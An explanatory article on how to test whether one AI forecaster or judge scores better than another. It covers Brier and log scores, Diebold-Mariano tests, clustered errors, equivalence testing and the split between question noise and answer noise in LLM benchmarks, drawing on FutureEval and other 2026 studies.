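# When one AI model is a better forecaster or judge than another: significance tests and score decompositions

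## Scored probabilities and what it means to be better

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that has not yet happened. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and researchers now ask large language models for them too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. Once enough events have resolved, a leaderboard can rank the models by average score. The ranking alone does not show whether the gap between two models exceeds what luck with the questions would produce, or what kind of errors each model makes. Statisticians use significance tests to answer the first question and split a model's score into components to answer the second.

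AI judges also produce probabilities. A judge is a model that grades answers, for instance by deciding whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Even when it answers only yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) obtains a probability from the next-token distribution, the probabilities a language model gives to each word or word fragment that could come next. It divides the probability on tokens that mean "yes" by the total on "yes" and "no" tokens. If the "yes" tokens hold 0.60 and the "no" tokens 0.15, the judge's probability is 0.8, though the printed verdict would show only "yes". One can also ask the judge to state a percentage, which may differ from the token probability. On 490 pairs of answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the judge's probability that the first answer was better with how often it was. Averaged over bands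 of probability, the stated probabilities were off by 0.12 and the token probabilities by 0.27. A score therefore applies to a model combined with a particular method of obtaining its probabilities.

The record of a forecaster or a judge is a list of pairs, each containing a stated probability p and an outcome y that equals 1 if the event happened (or the answer was correct) and 0 if not. The same scoring methods therefore apply to both. The main practical difference is that y comes from events for a forecaster, but from an answer key or human labels for a judge, and these can be wrong.

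### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all questions. The log score is the average of −ln(p) over the questions where the event happened and −ln(1 − p) over those where it did not, pooled together; in other words, it is the negative logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. Lower is better for both. A single forecast of 0.8 earns these penalties:

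| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Log score | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

Scoring conventions vary, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which ones each paper uses. Turtel and colleagues flip the sign of the log score so that higher is better, and Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, double the average Brier score.

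The Brier and log scores diverge for forecasts near 0 and 1. The Brier penalty is at most 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster's average log score becomes infinite if a single event happens that they gave a probability of 0. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was 0.223. The other 15% of trials can have added at most 0.15 to that score, so some of the 0% and 100% forecasts must have been wrong, which makes the model's log score infinite. Turtel and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9.

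Both scores are proper: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report its true belief. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

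q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The other term is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 from saying 0.8, 0.17 from saying 0.9 and 0.20 from saying 1.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. With the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. Counting wrong yes-or-no calls has a different flaw. It doesn't penalize honesty, but forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 receive the same penalty, so the count doesn't distinguish a hesitant model from a confident one.

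Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but they don't always give the best chance of topping a leaderboard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to exploit this. If a hundred questions about American politics all depend on one election, and each side has a 50% chance of winning, an honest forecaster says 0.5 on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and says 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, scoring 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is 0.41, which is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

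### References for a raw score

Is 0.19 a good Brier score? Nobody can say without knowing the questions. The two simplest references are forecasters that never read them.

A forecaster that always forecasts 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, whatever happens. One that always forecasts the base rate b, the share of questions in the set on which the event happened, gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.24 when 40% of the events happen and less than 0.05 when 5% do. On a set of such rare events, a model could score 0.06 and look very good, yet still be worse than the constant base-rate forecast. Similarly, when 80% of the answers are correct, a judge that assigns every answer a 0.8 probability of being correct gets a Brier score of 0.16 without examining any of them.

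This is why the base rate is usually the more informative reference. In the cancer-trial study, forecasting the base rate for every trial scored 0.193. The Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini models scored between 0.101 and 0.130, so their forecasts clearly reflected information about individual trials. DeepSeek scored 0.223, which is better than always forecasting 0.5 but worse than the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the Claude models' training data ended, the base rate scored 0.216, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. A score of 0.19 is therefore modestly better than the base rate on the Polymarket questions but roughly equal to it on the cancer trials.

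Some researchers report the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, so zero means no improvement over the reference. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, computed it for five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, of which 40% resolved "yes". Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored above zero, at 0.057, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored lowest, at −0.799.

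The last of these figures is suspect. Nel's prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number above one half on 299 of the 300 questions. Yet its separate yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, which would be impossible if it had answered "yes" to nearly everything, because only 40% of the events happened. Most likely it was reporting confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". If so, its score reflects a misread instruction at least as much as poor forecasting.

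The base rate of a set is known only after the questions have resolved, which gives this reference an advantage, though usually a small one. In Nel's full collection of 1,531 questions, the share of "yes" was 42.3%, and a forecaster who had used that figure on the 300 questions would have scored 0.2405 instead of 0.24. A market price is a far harder reference to beat, because it already reflects what the traders know about each question.

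### From an observed average to an expected score

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on Nel's questions, compared with 0.240 for the base rate. The gap of 0.013 comes from 300 questions that closed within 46 days in late 2025. Another 300 questions would have given a different gap, perhaps with the opposite sign.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A model's average score on the benchmark is then an estimate of its expected score, the average it would get over the whole population. For tests with right and wrong answers, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized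 accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's announcement, *New Report*, points out. Most people who consult a ranking want to know about performance on the wider population, since they will be asking their own questions.

Three quantities describe how far the estimate can be trusted.

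The standard error is the typical distance between an average measured on a sample and its true value. It equals the standard deviation of the individual values (their typical spread around the average) divided by the square root of the number of questions. For Opus 4.5, the value on each question is the base rate's penalty minus the model's. Nel's table of forecasts and outcomes in ten probability bands has enough detail to reconstruct these values roughly. Their standard deviation is about 0.25, so the standard error is about 0.25/√300, or 0.014. The gap is no bigger than its standard error. Halving that error would take four times as many questions.

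A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.041. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with Opus 4.5 being slightly worse than the constant, and also with an advantage three times the one observed.

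The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, by chance if there were no true gap. For Opus 4.5 it is about one in three. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A large p-value does not show that the two forecasters are equally good, and it is not the probability that they are; 300 questions may be too few to tell. Li and colleagues used 1,502 questions, so they could draw a much firmer conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score of 0.186 had a 95% interval from 0.176 to 0.196, well below the base rate's 0.216.

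A standard error accounts only for luck in which questions were drawn. If the questions come from a different population than the one a user cares about, the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong number. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and more than a quarter of Nel's questions were about sport. A standard error computed from such questions doesn't show how well a model forecasts monetary policy.

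### Four claims inside "better"

"Model A is a better forecaster than model B" can mean at least four things. Some can be true and others false on the same data, and each needs its own test.

Saying that model A is better than model B usually means that A has the lower expected score over a population of questions. The test checks whether the average gap between their scores is far from zero relative to its standard error.

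But someone with a particular question may not care about the average. Two models could be level overall because one is stronger on elections and the other on the weather, and a user who knew this would consult both. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) tests the hypothesis that nothing known beforehand predicts which of two forecasts will be more accurate. Rejecting it requires evidence that something known in advance, such as the topic, predicts the difference in accuracy. Li and colleagues' results hint at such a pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were almost level on cryptocurrency questions, at 0.164 and 0.165, but far apart on geopolitics, at 0.102 and 0.229. However, there were only 34 geopolitical questions, and a search through nine topics has a fair chance of finding a large gap by luck.

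A stronger claim is that A scores lower under every proper scoring rule. Every proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first, but the rules can disagree about imperfect ones, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that the disagreement can persist even with unlimited data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasts. The Korean space weather agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but lost on the log score because a flare it had effectively ruled out made its average infinite. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which errors matter most. One can avoid this choice by comparing the forecasters at every probability threshold at which somebody might act, for example by cancelling a launch when the risk passes 10%. If A does better at every threshold, it does better under every proper rule.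 A significant difference in Brier score does not establish this, because a test of the claim has to cover the whole range of thresholds.

Finally, A may have information that a reference forecast lacks, even when A's score is worse. DeepSeek lost to the base rate on the cancer trials, 0.223 to 0.193. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the stated probabilities to the observed outcomes and replaces each forecast with the value on the curve. DeepSeek's score improved to 0.148, because its original forecasts had distinguished between the trials but were far too confident. Clements and Harvey test for such information by combining two forecasts in a weighted sum and checking whether the second deserves any weight. If it deserves none, the first "encompasses" it. A model can also score better than the reference without adding any information, by copying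 it and correcting a steady bias.

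## Testing a score difference on the same questions

The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, is the standard way to test whether one of two systems answering the same questions has a lower expected score. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning the average score difference divided by a standard error that allows for related observations. The average is easy to compute, and most mistakes are made in estimating the standard error.

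### The test step by step

1. Score both systems on every question with the same rule.
2. On each question, subtract B's score from A's.
3. Average these differences over all n questions.
4. Estimate the standard error of the average. If the questions are independent, this is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.
5. Divide the average by its standard error. Compare the ratio with a normal distribution or, when there are few questions, with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails and therefore requires a larger ratio.

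The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. Here is the calculation for two invented models on five questions, with Brier penalties:

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's penalty | B's penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 | No | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
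| 4 | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A's average penalty is 0.222 and B's is 0.254, so the average difference is −0.032, in A's favour. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.075, which gives a standard error of 0.075/√5, or 0.034. Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives −0.95. With five questions, significance at the 5% level requires a ratio beyond ±2.78, compared with ±1.96 under the normal distribution. The difference is therefore not significant, and these five questions don't establish which model is better.

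The test does not require the Brier score. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) point out in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that it works with any loss function and with forecasts from unknown models, because it uses only the scores.

### Why pairing helps

Some questions are hard for everyone. In the table, both models did badly on question 4 and well on question 1, and this shared difficulty tells us nothing about which model is better. Subtracting question by question removes it, as the formula for the variance of a difference shows:

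Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when A and B tend to get large penalties on the same questions. The two models' penalties in the table have variances of 0.039 and 0.048, which add up to about 0.087. Twice the covariance is 0.082, so the variance of the differences is less than 0.006. Treating the two columns as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.13, which is four times too large, and would require about sixteen times as many questions to reach the same precision. If two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, a paired comparison needs a tenth as many questions as an unpaired one.

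Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, and even in an unpaired test. Leaderboards usually print a separate interval for each model, and readers often mistake overlap for a tie. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives results for two bots in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting bots run by Metaculus. Both bots used GPT-5.1 and the same prompt, but different amounts of reasoning. The high-reasoning bot averaged 11.3 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 15.5, and the standard one averaged 4.6, with an interval from 1.3 to 7.8 (higher is better). The intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is 6.8 points. If the two bots' scores were uncorrelated, the gap's standard error would be about 2.7 and the p-value about 0.01. Any positive correlation between the scores would make the evidence stronger.

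### Questions that share an event

The simple standard error in step 4 treats every question as a separate piece of evidence, which can be badly wrong. If the election gambler from the previous section picks the right winner, its penalty is 0.24 lower than the honest forecaster's on all hundred questions. Because the differences are identical, their standard deviation and standard error are both zero, so the formula treats one lucky guess as infinitely strong evidence that the gambler is the better forecaster.

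In less extreme cases, how much the simple standard error understates the true one depends on how many questions share an event and how closely their score differences move together. If questions come in groups of m, and differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so the true standard error is 1.7 times the simple one. Here ρ is the correlation between the score differences, not between the outcomes. Two models that give nearly identical forecasts about an election will have small score differences whoever wins. But if one model consistently favours a party more than the other does, their score differences on that election's questions will tend to have the same sign.

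Clustered standard errors deal with this by treating the event as the unit of evidence. The evaluator groups the questions into clusters by event, such as an election or a company's earnings report, and subtracts the overall average from each difference. The evaluator then adds up the results within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Results with the same sign within a cluster add up before the squaring, which makes the standard error larger. Miller recommends the same method for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text.

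Bootstrapping over clusters is an alternative to the formula. The evaluator draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many clusters as the original, then recomputes the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual questions instead would repeat the original mistake of treating questions in the same cluster as independent.

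Both methods need many clusters. A thousand questions about three events provide roughly as much information as three independent observations. If all the questions are about one election, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average sum to zero.

The same caution applies when a researcher counts comparisons instead of questions. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in reasoning effort, and the higher-reasoning bot won every time. Eight wins out of eight would have a probability of 0.004 if each comparison were an independent coin flip, but Wilson notes that the comparisons are not fully independent because all the bots forecast the same questions. If those questions happened to suit longer reasoning, all eight higher-reasoning bots could have benefited.

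### Overlapping time windows and small samples

Forecasts about different dates can also have correlated errors. Suppose a model forecasts every Monday whether the oil price will be higher four weeks later. Consecutive forecasts share three weeks, so a sudden war in those weeks affects both. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, state the general rule that even the best possible forecasts made k steps ahead can have correlated errors up to k − 1 steps apart.

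For forecasts made h steps ahead, the original Diebold-Mariano test therefore replaces the ordinary variance of the differences with the "long-run variance", which includes these correlations.

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. The standard error is ω divided by the square root of T, the number of forecasts. In the oil example h is 4, so the sum includes covariances one, two and three weeks apart. Positive covariances make the standard error larger.

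With short records this estimate is unreliable. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe a widely used correction from 1997, which multiplies the test ratio by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and uses the t distribution. For 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, the factor is 0.66, so a ratio of 2.5 falls to about 1.6 and loses its significance. For 99 one-step forecasts the factor is 0.995 and changes almost nothing.

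More seriously, the estimated long-run variance can be negative, and then the test can't be computed. In simulations of six-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero. In a two-sided test, every negative estimate then counts as a significant difference, which produces many false positives.

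Other variance estimators can't go negative. The Bartlett method gives less weight to covariances between forecasts that are further apart. Another estimator, which performed best overall in the simulations for multi-step forecasts, measures how strongly the differences fluctuate at the m lowest frequencies. The test then compares the ratio with a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in the variance estimate. With m = 4, the ratio has to exceed 2.31 instead of 1.96.

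Researchers can also keep only every k-th forecast, so that the windows no longer overlap. Diebold and Lopez describe this method and a variant that splits the forecasts into k such series and tests each at 1/k of the usual significance level. Both methods are simple but make real differences harder to detect.

If the score differences drift slowly over the whole record, no correction makes the test reliable. Coroneo and Iacone show that as this dependence grows, the test first loses power and then begins to reject true null hypotheses. The problem is most likely when one competitor is a naive benchmark. They compared a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. The constant was less accurate at short horizons, but even there the test found no significant advantage for the statistical forecast. The constant's errors persist for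 as long as inflation stays away from 2%, so the score differences persist too. A good forecaster's advantage can therefore be harder to establish against a bad competitor than against a decent one. Coroneo and Iacone also find that the bootstrap, which for time series resamples blocks of consecutive forecasts, is reliable only when the dependence is modest relative to the length of the record.

### Forecasts and the models behind them

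In a retrospective twenty years after the original paper, Diebold warned that economists were misusing the test to compare models. He and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts.

The distinction matters because a model must be fitted before it can forecast, and a good economic model can forecast worse than a cruder one simply because there was too little data to estimate its coefficients well. The Diebold-Mariano test takes the forecasts as given, including any estimation error, so it suits someone choosing between two suppliers of forecasts but not someone asking which theory of inflation is closer to the truth. Hansen and Timmermann, commenting on the retrospective, observed that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because such data are scarce.

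A language-model bot's forecasting record depends on its underlying model, its prompt, its search tool and how it combines several runs. FutureEval allows bot makers to change any of these during a season. A significant result shows that one bot's forecasts were better than another's by more than luck with the questions would explain, but it does not show which of these parts was responsible.

Econometricians have tests that account for estimation error and so compare the models themselves. These tests require details such as how much data each forecaster used and how they fitted the model, which commercial forecasters rarely disclose. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need them. It averages the score differences over a short window, slides the window through the record and takes the most extreme average, relative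 to its standard error. Since this is the largest of many values, a threshold of 1.96 would produce too many false positives. The test instead uses a higher threshold derived from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities.

Short windows help because estimation error is usually small compared with the luck in a handful of forecasts. Averaging over a very long record removes most of the luck, so the remaining estimation error can distort the test. Demetrescu and colleagues prove that the estimation error stays negligible when they combine short windows, provided the windows are a small enough fraction of the record. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the forecasts were made.

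The method can also detect differences that an average over the full record can miss, such as those that cancel out. When applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economists, it showed that the professionals beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions and were about equal to them in calmer periods. The null hypothesis is stricter because it requires the two forecasters to have equal expected scores at every point in time. Rejecting it does not establish which one is better on average. A small, steady advantage is also hard to see in any short window. The loss functions in the paper include squared error, the basis of the Brier score, but not the log score.

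### Professionals and bots in FutureEval

FutureEval compares AI systems with skilled people on the same questions. In spring 2026, bots and ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, answered the same 99 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

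The bot team was the ten bots that had scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions, which were used for the comparison, would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

The head-to-head score on each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. On yes-or-no questions the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so the analysis is a Diebold-Mariano test with the log score. If the professionals give an event a probability of 0.8 and the bots give it 0.7, the bots lose 13 points if the event happens and gain 41 if it does not.

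Six seasons have included such a comparison. The averages come from Wilson and, for the latest season, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
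| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | No |

The summer interval is reconstructed from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value means the average is about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.2.

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average difference. For 99 questions, the t distribution puts those limits 1.98 standard errors from the average, so the standard error is 3.62/1.98, or about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives the standard deviation of the differences across questions, about 18 points. The average difference of 1.25 points is only 0.69 standard errors from zero. Wilson gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247, equivalent to a two-sided value of about 0.49, which is comparable with the summer's 0.935.

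The bots gained 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, far too much to attribute to luck with the questions. The two seasons used different questions, so the variances add and there is no covariance to subtract. The standard errors were about 4.3 and 1.8, which makes the standard error of the change √(4.3² + 1.8²), or 4.7. The gain is four times that. From spring to summer the bots gained another point, a change with a p-value of 0.784.

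Less contentious questions in the spring can explain only part of the drop in the average gap between the two teams. The spread per question fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18, which would bring any two teams closer together, but the gap should then have shrunk roughly in proportion. Instead, it fell from about half of the spread to less than a tenth of it.

The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, or about 63 of the 99. Diebold and Lopez describe a sign test for such counts, which compares them with coin flips and assumes nothing about the size of the differences. If each side were equally likely to win a question, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The average score difference was still close to zero because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

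The two tests' results are consistent, because the sign test concerns the median difference and the Diebold-Mariano test concerns the mean. The mean is better for judging forecasters, because counting wins rewards exaggerated forecasts. When an event has a true probability of 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.9 beats one who says 0.8 80% of the time, despite having a worse expected score. The professionals' 64% win rate could therefore reflect greater skill, or bolder forecasts that scored much worse when they were wrong.

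The score also depends on which bots are in the team. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team of ten scored −1.25. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the top ten scored −0.26. The claim that bots match professionals can therefore apply at most to the median forecast of a carefully chosen group.

### How many questions a small gap requires

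Suppose the true gap were exactly the 1.25 points observed in spring. A tournament with 99 questions would find a significant difference only about 10% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and they usually plan for at least 80%. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 puts the expected result far enough beyond that threshold that 80% of samples will cross it. With the unrounded spread of 18.15 and a gap of 1.25, n is about 1,650, or nearly seventeen seasons of the 99-question spring tournament. One season gives 80% power only for gaps of about 5 points or more, so it could easily detect the gaps of 2025 but has little chance of detecting one as small as the latest estimates.

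The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumed spread. With the 42-point spread of Q2 2025, the same gap would require almost 8,800 questions. A few extreme questions can increase the spread because the log score has no upper limit. If the bots gave 40% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 2%, that question would add 300 points to the total and 3 points to a 99-question average. Asking each model the same question several times can remove the part of the spread that comes from inconsistent answers, but not the part that comes from the questions.

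Even more questions are needed if some of them depend on the same event. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in the bots' own tournament, but it gives every question in the comparison with professionals a weight of 1. The published interval also treats those 99 questions as independent. If they came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between the score differences within each group, the variance would be 1.6 times as large and the number of questions needed would rise from 1,650 to about 2,650.

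### Testing for equality

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) explains this parity as being "statistically indistinguishable" from skilled human forecasters. By that definition, parity is easiest to reach with very little data. The two models in the five-question table are statistically indistinguishable, as almost any two forecasters would be after five questions. The Q4 2024 result in FutureEval was not significant either, but it should not have been taken for a tie, since the professionals were ahead by 8.9 points.

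To show that two forecasters are about equal, one has to start from the hypothesis that they differ and look for evidence against it. In an equivalence test, that hypothesis is that the gap between their scores is at least as large as some margin, in either direction. The test runs a one-sided test in each direction, and each must reject its null hypothesis at the 5% level to conclude that the forecasters are about equal. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate on its side.

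For spring 2026 the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8.

With a margin of 3 points, the test fails because the data rule out a bot advantage of 3 points or more (p = 0.01) but not a professional advantage of that size (p = 0.17).

With a margin of 5 points, the test succeeds. The harder direction, ruling out a professional advantage of 5 points or more, has a p-value of 0.02. The wider 95% interval also fits barely inside the margin, with a lower end of −4.87. This result depends on the questions being independent. If they came in the groups of three described above, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 2.3, the 90% interval would extend slightly beyond −5, and the test would fail.

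The summer result is closer to zero but is weaker evidence of equality, because its standard error of about 3.2 gives a 90% interval from roughly −5.6 to 5, which does not fit inside a 5-point margin. Judging by the averages alone, the bots would seem closer to proven parity in December than in September.

The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which an evaluator has to fix before seeing the data. Anyone who looked at the spring interval first could choose 5 points and claim equivalence, or choose 3 and deny it. The margin should reflect how large a difference would matter to someone using the forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score 5 points lower than the professionals if they gave 57% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 60%. That difference may be trivial for a newspaper but expensive for a trader who makes thousands of bets.

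A difference can also be significant when the teams are equivalent within the chosen margin. If 10,000 independent questions produced the same average difference and spread, the 95% interval would run from about −1.6 to −0.9. The professionals would be significantly better, but the two teams would still be equivalent within 3 points. Far fewer questions could be enough to show that equivalence. If the spread stays at 18, the test would have an 80% chance of showing it with about 310 questions when the teams are truly level, or about 670 when the professionals are really 1.25 points ahead.

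## Question noise and answer noise in language-model scores

A language model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its benchmark score depends on luck with the answers as well as the questions. Miller's 2024 paper, the origin of much current practice in reporting such scores, splits a score's variance into these two parts. Question noise comes from the random draw of questions, and answer noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs.

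### The law of total variance

On each question a model has an expected score, the average it would get over endless attempts. Let Q be the variance of these expected scores across questions, and let R be the variance between repeated answers to one question, averaged over all questions. The law of total variance states that a single attempt at a randomly drawn question has variance Q + R. With N independent questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

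(Q + R/K) / N

Asking each question more times reduces only the answer noise. As K grows, R/K shrinks towards zero but Q stays the same, and only adding questions reduces the effect of Q.

If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the question noise Q is 1/12 and the answer noise R is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds. If the model answers in a single token, the evaluator can remove R without repetition by scoring the probability of the correct token instead of the printed answer.

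Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as a substitute for repeated runs. If the model in the example answers true-or-false questions and always gives its more likely answer at temperature 0, R falls to zero but Q triples to 1/4. A single run is then as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise.

Temperature 0 does not make answers repeatable, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, compared two runs of the same model at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of tasks that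 the DeepSWE-preview model solved from 31.4% to 20.4%, but the standard deviation between runs stayed at about one percentage point.

### Single scores and comparisons

Question noise is often larger than answer noise in a single model's score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model succeeded on all five runs or failed on all five for 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most erratic model's by 23%. The study used a low temperature, 0.3, and problems that were mostly very easy or very hard for a given model, so answer noise could be larger in other tests.

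Comparing two models changes the balance. If Q now stands for the question variance of the score differences, the variance of the average difference is

(Q + R₁/K + R₂/K) / N

where R₁ and R₂ are the two models' answer variances. Subtraction cancels the difficulty that the models share, which can make Q very small. It cancels none of the answer noise, because each model's luck on a given attempt is independent of the other's, so the two answer variances add up.

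Take 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty and two models whose expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. With one answer per question, a test has 80% power for a gap of about 13 points. With ten answers it has the same power for a gap of about 7. (Miller prints 7.5 for this example, from a question variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

### A rule of thumb from 100,000 model pairs

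Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise on real benchmarks using paired comparisons of more than 100,000 model pairs. Answer noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about a thousand times, question noise typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as answer noise.

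The total was also predictable. If a model has accuracy p on N questions and another model of similar strength answers them too, once each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/N)

This is also the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy. An unpaired comparison would have a standard error √2 times as large.

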